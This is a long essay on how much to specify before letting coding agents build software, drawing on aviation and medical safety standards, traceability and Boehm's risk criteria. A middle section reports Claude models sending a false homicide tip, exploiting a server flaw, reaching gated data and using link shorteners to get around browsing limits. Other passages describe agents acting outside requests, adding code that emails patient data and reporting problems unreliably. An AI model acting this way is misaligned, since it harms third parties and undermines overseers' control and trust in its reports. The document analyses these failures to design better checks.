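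A few lines can also help keep an agent within its task. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of runs. The agent never acted outside the request when the request ended with a short statement of what the agent could and could not do, but it did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from having to state one's goals, regardless of how the agent uses the document. People told them that a draft made them ask whether it was what they wanted. Berry and Wing made a similar suggestion in 1984 about thinking through a problem twice. If this is right, a principal who lets an agent write the specification and only skims it loses most of the benefit, and any other way of thinking through one's goals before delegating should work about as well.

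The small difference in Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment fits this explanation, because no person stated any goals beyond the original request. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that specifications don't help much. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. People would do the same tasks with a specification that the agent receives, with one that they write but withhold from the agent, and with none. If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third, the benefit would come from writing the specification. Until someone runs the experiment, the clinic's manager could spend ten minutes writing down what the reminders must and must not do before asking the agent for a draft, then compare the draft with those notes.

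## Safety standards that require traceable requirements

The last premise of the argument for a loose brief is that nothing irreversible happens before someone corrects the faults. A good specification makes faults less likely, but rewriting the specification or the program can't undo what the program has already done. Engineers who write software for aircraft, medical devices and cars have the same problem with much more at stake, and they have safety standards to deal with it. An incident in July 2026 shows how an agent can act long before anyone reviews its work, although it didn't involve software of this kind.

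### A false tip to the police

Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

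The instructions sensibly told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in *AM-BENCH*. When a constraint was left unstated, agents usually finished the job and violated that constraint.

The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it. They found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was small only because the website treated the tip as spam. If a detective had spent a day on it, correcting the test could not have recovered that time.

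Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, all with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Claude models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own browsing tool. Anthropic attributes most of these to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given.

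*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic added that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic filters (classifiers). An agent that works around restrictions may also work around written ones. Anthropic therefore turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, a control that works whether or not the model understands its instructions. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosures also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

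### What the four standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, meaning that a system reliably does what is needed to prevent harm, such as stopping a factory press when a worker opens the guard. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft.

Under all four, engineers first work out what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. They then assign the software a level, which determines how much evidence they have to produce. The higher levels often require more independence between the people who do the work and the people who check it.

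| Standard | Levels, from least to most serious | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | E to A | Someone independent must meet 2 objectives at level D and 30 at level A |
| IEC 62304 | Class A to class C | Not graded; the class determines the activities and documents |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to ASIL D | At ASIL D, the safety assessor must come from outside the responsible department |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | The assessor ranges from an independent person to an independent organisation |

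Independence guards against an agent making the same wrong assumption in the specification, the tests and the code when it writes all three.

The standards also require written requirements, tests based on them, and traceability. Traceability means recorded links, in both directions, between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that forward links confirm that the team has built and tested every requirement, and backward links confirm that each line of code and each test has a requirement that justifies it.

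DO-178C also requires a check of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level C, tests based on the requirements must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose the clinic's program texts a patient if the appointment is going ahead and the patient has not opted out. Three tests are enough, one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails and one where only the second fails. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. If some code never runs during these tests, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is unnecessary.

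### One requirement, followed in both directions

A reminder program probably wouldn't have to meet any of these standards, but traceability works the same way on a small scale. The third column lists parts of the clinic's program.

| Requirement | Reason | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Text patients who have an appointment tomorrow | Patients forget | `choose_patients` | T1 |
| R2. Skip patients who have opted out | They have refused texts | `check_opt_out` | T2 |
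| R3. Never name the psychiatric department | A relative may read the phone | `write_message` | None |
| None | None | `email_patient_list` | T3 |

R3 has a reason and some code, but no test. The program may meet the requirement today because the agent happened to write "your appointment at the clinic". If a receptionist later asks for more informative messages, the agent could add the department's name and every test would still pass. The manager can catch this with a test that books an invented patient into the psychiatric department and checks that the message doesn't name the department.

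The last row shows the opposite problem, code that no requirement calls for. The agent added code that emails the full patient list to the manager every night, perhaps as a backup. Its test passes, so someone looking only at test results would not notice that the code is unrequested or that it sends private data by email. The manager should either delete the code or decide that the clinic needs a backup and write a requirement for a safer one.

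DO-178C calls a requirement "derived" if engineers add it during development and it doesn't come directly from a higher-level one. Engineers must report derived requirements to the people assessing the system's safety, because a sensible technical choice can create a new hazard. The same rule would suit coding agents. If the agent had to list the nightly email as a derived requirement, the manager could reject it before any email went out.

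A complete table can still be misleading. If T1 only counts the lines marked "sent" in the program's own log, the table will show code and a test for R1 even when the program contacts nobody. The table shows which links are missing, but someone has to read the test to find out whether it checks the requirement.

### What the standards say about the order of work

Many engineers associate these standards with waterfall development, with some basis. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2013) write in *Safety standards and Scrum* that the standards' developers had plan-driven processes in mind. The usual example is the V-model, which pairs each stage of specification with a later stage of testing.

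The standards themselves are more flexible. IEC 61508 permits any software lifecycle model that meets its objectives and requirements. It assumes that the safety requirements exist before work on the functional software requirements begins, but one of its notes calls specifying the software's safety functions "an iterative procedure". EN 50128, a railway standard, explicitly allows iteration within and between phases. Stålhane and colleagues add that the standard lists documents in an ideal waterfall sequence that isn't meant as a schedule.

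DO-178C takes a similar approach. The European aviation regulator EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities that can meet them, and evidence that the team has met them. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* concludes that the standard works with virtually any development model. IEC 62304 doesn't require a particular model either. ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference, but the 2018 edition accepts agile methods if the team doesn't use them to omit safety measures or essential documents.

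So a team can discover some requirements by building, provided that the requirements, code, tests and reviews all agree at release. This is less restrictive than DOD-STD-2167, which required contractors to settle the requirements for each major piece of software before designing it. It is still far stricter than a loose brief, because the team has to add every discovery to the written requirements and the tests before anyone relies on the product.

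### SafeScrum and TIR45

SafeScrum adapts Scrum to IEC 61508. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012), in *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, checked whether ordinary Scrum would satisfy each of 372 sections and bullet points in the standard's software part. They had doubts about 49. They then moved most of the planning and safety analysis outside Scrum, which left 15 that needed some adaptation: seven on documentation and proof of compliance, four on design, three on planning and one on traceability.

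Before the first sprint (a short round of work in Scrum), the team defines the system's concept and scope, analyses the hazards, writes the overall safety requirements and settles the high-level design. It then keeps two cross-referenced lists, one of safety requirements and one of ordinary functions.

The safety list might require the factory press to stop within a fifth of a second when someone opens the guard. The functional list might include a screen that counts finished parts. If the factory manager wants a different screen, the team can change it in the next sprint. But if the screen shares a processor with the stopping function, a cross-reference prompts the team to check that the new version doesn't delay the stop.

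Each sprint includes planning, building, testing and verification, and the team updates the traceability links as a separate task. At the end of the sprint, the team validates the increment twice, once against its functional requirements and once for reliability, availability, maintenance and safety. If the second validation reveals a new hazard, the team adds a safety requirement. A final validation follows the last sprint.

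Stålhane and colleagues justify the two lists by observing that safety requirements are fairly stable while functional ones can change a lot. They also cite a tutorial by Morsicato and Shoemaker, who found most of the hazards in their own work as the system evolved. Both observations can be true if new hazards are few compared with functional changes, but the tutorial is a good reason to repeat the hazard analysis as the product grows.

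Medical software has its own guidance, TIR45, which the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) first published in 2012. The current version is *Guidance on the use of AGILE practices in the development of medical device software* (2023). According to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, TIR45's main claim is that agile teams can comply with the regulations. AAMI relates agile practices to IEC 62304 and to the standards for quality and risk management.

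TIR45 divides the work into four layers: the project, the release, the increment and the individual story. Overall planning and the main architectural decisions happen at the project layer. Within a single story, a team can analyse the requirements, design, build and test, then update the documents to match the result. Greenlight Guru's *AAMI TIR45* also lists advice to define the lifecycle model at the start, show how an incremental model meets the regulations, and manage changes carefully so that rapid work doesn't introduce new risks.

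There is little evidence that these adaptations work in practice. In 2012 Stålhane and colleagues found that most publications analysed whether agile methods could fit the standards, and few reported experience of using the methods. They cite Ge, Paige and McDermid's claim that nobody had documented a successful use of existing agile methods on a real industrial safety-critical project. They also name companies that were already using such methods, including the air-traffic operator Avinor, so evidence may be scarce partly because companies had not published their experience.

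One of the studies they review, by Wils and colleagues, examined agile principles for the avionics company Barco. It concluded that agile development would increase feedback and permit shorter iterations, but it assessed agile's fit with DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, more than it measured results. *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, a later work by Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, assessed 50 agile practices and described what each would need to satisfy standards such as IEC 61508. It includes field experience for some of them. None of these studies compared the safety of similar products built with and without the agile adaptations.

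### How re-verification limits the pace

The main practical objection to short rounds is that a change can invalidate evidence the team has already gathered. In a study of DO-178B that Stålhane and colleagues also review, Chisholm identified refactoring validated or certified code as a particular problem. Even a clean-up that should not change the behaviour of certified software can require new tests and reviews.

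When a company modifies software that EASA has already approved, EASA expects it to analyse the impact of the change and then do the verification the analysis shows is necessary, which may not mean repeating every earlier check. The analysis covers the edited lines, parts the change affects indirectly, hardware, interfaces, configuration data and tools. Traceability makes the analysis easier because the links show which requirements and tests depend on the changed code.

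Some of the work hardly depends on the size of the change. Suppose every release of the press's software needs five days of hardware tests and independent review, plus half a day for each change. With *k* changes in a release, the average verification time per change is

5/*k* + 0.5 days.

Verifying a single change takes 5.5 days, but when ten are released together, verification averages one day per change. The team therefore has a strong reason to release in batches, although a worker then waits longer for an urgent fix. If an agent cuts the programming time for a single change from two days to ten minutes, the time to release it falls only from 7.5 days to about 5.5.

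This limits how often a team can release, but the team can build more often. Stålhane and colleagues point out that a team can run unfinished increments in a simulation even if it can't install them for the customer. An agent could try 20 versions of the parts counter against a simulated press in a day, and only the chosen one would need full verification. Real use will still reveal some requirements that a simulation can't, and meeting those will take a full release cycle.

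Stålhane and colleagues also expected that validating each increment would shorten the final validation and make certification cheaper, but they had not measured this. Total validation time could rise, because parts that change must be validated again. Suppose a product has 20 parts, each takes two days to validate, and a quarter of them change after their first validation. Validating every part once at the end takes 40 days, while validating as the team goes takes 50. The extra ten days may still be worthwhile, because the team can correct an early fault before other parts depend on it.

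### Cheaper evidence, and evidence made for the auditor

Myklebust and others studied how to reduce the cost of documentation under IEC 61508 by reusing information that agile teams already produce. Coding agents could reduce it much further. They can draft requirements, suggest links and write up a change in minutes, and they can update every affected document when a requirement changes, which people tend to postpone.

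*DO-178C Traceability*, by the developer leocamello, describes a tool in which an AI model drafts the documents and a person reviews them. Deterministic scripts then identify which requirements have tests and where links are missing. This division is sensible because a script that counts links can't make up missing ones.

The companion page *DO-178C*, by leocamello, goes further and argues that such scripts inherently provide the independence the standard requires, because the AI that wrote the documents doesn't produce the audit. That overstates what the scripts can do. A script can confirm that R1 links to T1, but it won't detect that T1 reads a false log. Someone independent still has to judge whether the test checks the requirement.

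Agents also make it easy to produce requirements after the fact. An agent could read the clinic's finished program and write, "The system shall email the patient list to the manager every night." It could then link this requirement to the code and to T3, filling the empty row in the table without making the email any safer. A requirement derived from the code will match the code even where the code is wrong. The "reason" column gives some protection if each entry must cite a hazard or a decision by a named person, because an auditor can ask that person about the decision.

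Parnas and Clements also accepted documents that misrepresent the order of the work, but those documents recorded the team's real decisions and reasons. Stålhane and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a set of documents that exist by the end of the project, because much of the evidence they look for is about what people did during it. For example, auditors need a record that an independent engineer reviewed the design, but an agent can write a convincing one even if no review took place.

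DO-178C also says that if a company wants to use a tool's output without verifying it, the company has to qualify the tool, meaning prove that it is dependable. EASA describes five levels of qualification, with the strictest for tools that produce level A software. A company can let a coding agent write such software and verify all of it in the usual way. If it wants to skip some of the verification because the agent is usually right, it has to qualify the agent, which would be difficult for a system that can give different answers to the same request. Much of the checking therefore remains even if agents write the code faster, at least for the most dangerous software.

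The clinic needs far less evidence than an aircraft manufacturer, but it can use SafeScrum's two lists. The rules on opt-outs, sending hours and the psychiatric department belong on the safety list, each with a test that someone other than the coding agent has checked. The layout of the receptionists' screen can go on the other list and can change as often as every hour. The manager should also keep the password for the real texting account from the agent until every test on the safety list passes, so that the agent can't text a patient by mistake before then.

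## Criteria for choosing between planning and iteration

SafeScrum lets a team redesign a parts counter in any sprint but more tightly controls the rule for stopping the factory press, because a mistake in that rule could injure someone. In the 1980s, Barry Boehm had proposed more generally that the risk of leaving each part of a product open should determine how much of it the team specifies. He and Richard Turner later developed a chart for choosing between plan-driven and agile methods. They had human builders in mind, so a principal with a coding agent has to reconsider each of the chart's factors.

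### Boehm's spiral model

Boehm's *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* describes a project as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the team states its objectives for some part of the product, lists the alternatives and constraints, and identifies what is most likely to make the project fail. It then chooses an inexpensive way to reduce that risk, such as a prototype, a simulation or a user questionnaire.

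The next step depends on the risks that remain. If the team might still build the wrong user interface, it makes a better prototype and may never write a specification. If the greater risk is that separately built parts won't fit together, the team writes requirements and a design in the waterfall order. Each cycle ends with a review, where the people concerned decide whether to commit to another cycle. According to *Iterative and Incremental Development*, Tom Gilb and IBM had already used or recommended variations of this approach, but Boehm formalised it and made it prominent.

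Boehm also considered software that writes software, which in the 1980s worked only for small products in a few areas. He thought a team could use it to make quick prototypes or to generate the product from a specification, depending on the risks.

In a later report, Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, measures risk as

risk exposure = probability of loss × size of loss.

More testing before a release lowers the risk from faults but raises the risk from reaching the market late. The right amount of testing is the amount that minimizes the sum of these risks, and it is much smaller for a web company than for a nuclear power plant. Boehm's rule for specifications is to specify something precisely if leaving it loose is risky, and to leave it loose if specifying it precisely is risky.

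In the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer wrote a response time of under one second into the contract for a large information system. After 2,000 pages of requirements, the designers found that this would take more than 25 powerful computers and cost nearly $100 million. The team then built a prototype and found that a four-second response time would satisfy users 90% of the time and cost $30 million. In the break-even formula for late changes, specifying the response time up front had a negative *p*, because it made a wrong build more likely.

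Boehm lists six conditions for specifying everything first:

- people can know the requirements before building starts;
- the requirements have no unresolved, high-risk consequences;
- they will not change much;
- they fit what users, customers, builders and other parties expect;
- the team understands the right architecture;
- there is enough time to work in sequence.

Leaving the requirements unwritten is a risk if all six conditions hold, but if any of them fails, a complete specification commits the project to requirements that may be wrong.

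The spiral model relies on people recognising the risks. Boehm warned that an inexperienced team may write at length about the parts it understands and say little about the dangerous ones, which gives "an illusion of progress". A coding agent could likewise write a page on date formats for the clinic and one line on opting out. Experts also miss risks, as Boehm's team at TRW did when it used the model to develop a set of programming tools and underestimated how many projects would refuse to work on a Unix computer.

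### Five factors on one chart

*Balancing Agility and Discipline* (Boehm and Turner, 2003) describes the "home ground" of each kind of method, the conditions in which it is most likely to succeed. It describes these conditions with five factors, each with its own scale.

| Factor | Measure | Agile end | Points between | Plan-driven end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | People on the project | 3 | 10, 30, 100 | 300 |
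| Criticality | What a fault could cost | Comfort | Discretionary money, essential money, one life | Many lives |
| Dynamism | Requirements that change each month | 50% | 30%, 10%, 5% | 1% |
| Personnel | People who can only follow set procedures / people who can adapt a method | 0% / 35% | 10% / 30%, 20% / 25%, 30% / 20% | 40% / 15% |
| Culture | People who thrive on chaos rather than order | 90% | 70%, 50%, 30% | 10% |

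A team of three can settle most questions by talking, but a team of 30 has 435 pairs of people and needs documents. Agile methods need skilled people throughout the project, because the team keeps making decisions that a plan-driven team makes at the start. The culture criterion is whether people are comfortable with a lot of freedom or prefer clear procedures.

*Architected Agile Solutions for Software-Reliant Systems* (Boehm, Lane and Koolmanojwong, 2010) shows why dynamism matters by estimating the work of keeping documents current. Very reliable software averages about 120 pages of documents per thousand lines of code, or 120,000 pages for a million-line program. If 1% of those pages change each month, a team of 160 has to rewrite 7.5 pages per person every month, and the load rises to 75 pages each if 10% change.

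The chart has five axes that start from a shared centre, which is the agile end of each scale. The team marks its project on each axis and joins the marks. A small shape around the centre suggests an agile method, and a large one near the edge suggests a plan-driven method.

Many projects produce a lopsided shape, and for these Boehm and colleagues recommend designing the system to separate the parts likely to change from the rest. The team then uses agile methods for those parts and plan-driven methods elsewhere. If the team isn't sure how to rate a risk, it first builds a prototype or collects data. It adjusts the balance between agile and plan-driven methods as the work goes on.

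For the clinic, this means keeping the receptionists' screen separate from the code that decides who gets a text, so that an agent changing the screen can't also edit that code. Otherwise, the manager still has to check the rules about recipients after every new layout.

### Where the criteria came from and how they have fared

The main objection to the chart is that it rests largely on expert judgement. In an appendix, Boehm and Turner acknowledge that relatively little data on agile methods was available. The agile manifesto was only two years old. They included some experimental findings and some estimates from COCOMO II, a model that uses data from past projects to predict software costs. Boehm had decades of experience with large projects, so the directions of the scales deserve some trust, but there is no reason to treat 30 people or 5% a month as a measured threshold.

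Spurrier and Topi (2023), in *Teaching How to Select an Optimal Agile, Plan-Driven, or Hybrid Software Development*, expanded the five factors to 14 and used them to analyse interviews with 22 leaders of business software projects. Their version separates whether people can understand the requirements at the start from whether the requirements will stay the same, which "dynamism" tends to merge. They also expect building in rounds to be nearly always better than building in a single pass, so the choice is how much to specify before the rounds begin. In their hybrid, a team fixes a minimum and maximum scope and lets the remaining requirements emerge between those limits.

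The interviews describe how experienced people choose a method, but they cannot show that a project would have done worse with another. Surveys have the same weakness. *Catching up with Method and Process Practice* (2021) analysed 732 responses to an international survey and found that three-quarters of companies mixed methods. It also found that company size influenced how well an approach suited its goals. This is some indirect support for the size factor, although a large company can consist of many small teams. The related *Towards the statistical construction of hybrid development methods* (2021) found mixed methods in companies of every size and industry, so the lopsided shape may be normal.

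*Agile, Traditional, and Hybrid Approaches to Project Success* (Gemino, Reich and Serrador, 2021) found that hybrid approaches were about as effective as fully agile ones. The choice could still matter for individual projects, because the averages could be equal if agile methods were better for half of them and hybrids for the other half. A proper test would compare the results of teams using different methods on similar projects, at several positions on the chart. Such a test used to be far too expensive, but coding agents could now build the same small program many times with each method.

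### The five factors when the builder is an agent

**Size.** A fast agent reduces the number of people on a project while increasing the volume of work, so size is better measured by the amount of work per hour of available human review than by headcount. Jarred Sumner's conversion of Bun involved few enough people to fall at the agile end of the scale, where conversation can replace documents, but he needed a written guide so that the many copies of Claude would translate the code consistently.

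**Criticality.** This factor hardly changes when an agent does the work, because a text message that reveals a psychiatric appointment does the same harm whoever wrote the program. Boehm and colleagues call the agile promise to fix a problem by next month "OK for discomfort; not for safety". An agent can fix the problem by this afternoon, which limits harm that accumulates, such as a daily overcharge, provided somebody notices. The original scale also needs to cover privacy, which has no obvious place in its range from comfort through money to lives.

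**Dynamism.** A project can tolerate more change in its requirements when agents can redo work quickly. Planners benefit too, because an agent can update the documents that used to overwhelm a team, but checking the updates still takes a long time. If 10% of the 120,000 pages change in a month and someone reads each changed page for two minutes, the reading takes 400 hours. The evidence for tolerating change is stronger for added requirements than for reversed ones. Agents in FeatureLoop coped fairly well with new requirements, but no later request contradicted an earlier one.

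**Personnel.** Skill now has two parts, the agent's ability to build and the principal's ability to judge. The Swiss medical practice had an agent that could produce a working patient system and an owner who couldn't tell that anyone could access the records. The principal's ability varies with the subject. The clinic's manager can judge the wording of a message at a glance but probably can't judge access rules, so it makes sense to iterate on the wording and specify the access rules with an expert's help.

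**Culture.** For an agent, the useful question is how far the principal can trust it to report problems, including gaps in the brief and its own failures, since it makes little sense to ask whether an agent thrives on chaos. Agents have reported problems poorly so far, as Tang and colleagues' logs showed. A longer specification only partly helps, because agents also broke constraints that developers had stated. With either approach, if an agent's reports are unreliable, the principal needs checks that don't depend on them.

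### Three factors to add

Recent experiments and cases suggest three more factors, but nobody has yet tested them as criteria for choosing a method.

The **quality of the check** is how reliably it rejects work that only looks right. The agent's own report is the weakest check, tests the agent can see are better, and held-out tests of real results, such as delivery receipts, are better still. The agent can work through many rounds alone if the check is good, but extra rounds against a poor check may only make the work better at passing it, as *SpecBench* showed.

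**Availability of the principal** compares the hours that person has with the hours the work requires of them. The clinic's manager has two hours a day for increments that take nine hours to judge, a ratio of about 0.2. A low ratio is a reason to settle more in advance or to slow the agent down. Availability is not one of the chart's axes, but earlier writers considered similar conditions. Boehm wanted each party's representatives to be knowledgeable, committed and able to make decisions for their organisation, and Spurrier and Topi list highly available customers among the conditions for agile work.

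**Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo a mistake, and for how long. It differs from criticality. Losing a database is serious but reversible if there is a good backup, while a text sent at three in the morning is a minor nuisance but can't be unsent. Software that is easy to change can also become hard to replace once people depend on it. Boehm calls this "information sclerosis" and gives the example of someone who made a system's equipment codes easier to understand, then learned that a committee had just adopted the old codes as the company standard. Similarly, an agent can replace a temporary phone list in minutes, but if the clinic's receptionists have built their morning routine around it, they will need longer to change their routine.

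A good score on one factor shouldn't compensate for a bad one on another. Sending real texts is unsafe if the only check is the program's own log, even with an available manager and a skilled agent.

### Three jobs compared

The table applies the revised factors to the clinic's prototype, the clinic's live service, and a port, which moves an existing program to another programming language. The port is similar to Bun's and has a full test suite that works for both versions. The entries for the clinic are rough guesses.

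| Factor | Clinic prototype | Live reminder service | Port with a full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to review | One small program | Up to 12 increments a day | Hundreds of thousands of lines |
| Criticality | Comfort | Privacy and missed appointments | Depends on who uses the program |
| Requirements changing each month | Half or more | Perhaps 10% | Almost none |
| Principal's ability to judge | Good | Good on patients, poor on security | Good |
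| Need to trust the agent's reports | Low | High without receipts | Low where tests exist |
| Quality of the check | People look at the screen | Receipts and approved scenarios | Strong but incomplete |
| Principal's availability | Present throughout | Two hours a day | Mainly at the start and before release |
| Reversibility | Complete | None once a text has gone | High while the old version still works |

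On the original chart, the two clinic jobs would match in size, personnel and culture, since they involve the same few people. The live service would be further from the centre on the dynamism and criticality axes. But the most important difference is reversibility, which the chart leaves out.

For the prototype, the manager should first limit the experiment to invented patients, with no access to the texting service or real records, and choose a question for it to answer, such as whether the receptionists can use the list at a busy desk. Everything else can stay open, including the wording, the layout and even whether the clinic should send texts or make phone calls. A loose brief is better here because writing detailed requirements would take longer than building a version and might commit the clinic to a bad idea before anyone has tried it.

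**The live service.** The manager should settle who may receive a text, when, what it must never reveal, who can see the records, and what happens if the texting service fails. Each of these needs an acceptance test before the agent connects to real patients. The layout of the receptionists' screen can stay open and change as often as they like. New features, such as offering free evening slots, can also stay open, since the clinic will learn only from use whether it needs them. Using the minimum and maximum scope that Spurrier and Topi describe, the manager could require the first release to handle opt-outs and cancellations and forbid it to charge anyone or change an appointment. One doctor's patients could then try it for two weeks. Boehm and colleagues also recommend dividing the system in mixed cases, but here the part specified up front is whatever cannot be undone.

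The port comes closest to meeting Boehm's six conditions, because the old program already shows what the new one must do. The team should first decide which behaviour has to stay the same, including the program's speed and the computers it must run on. It should postpone new features until the port is finished, so that any difference between the two versions is probably a mistake. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the tests. The team should also list what the tests don't cover and run both versions on real inputs to look for differences there.

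The team can leave the internal structure of the new code and the order of the work undecided. Settled requirements are also no reason to build everything in one pass. Sumner began with a small trial, and GitHub worked in batches. The team should test the exact version that users will receive, since one of Bun's regressions appeared only in that version. It should also keep the old program ready to reinstall.
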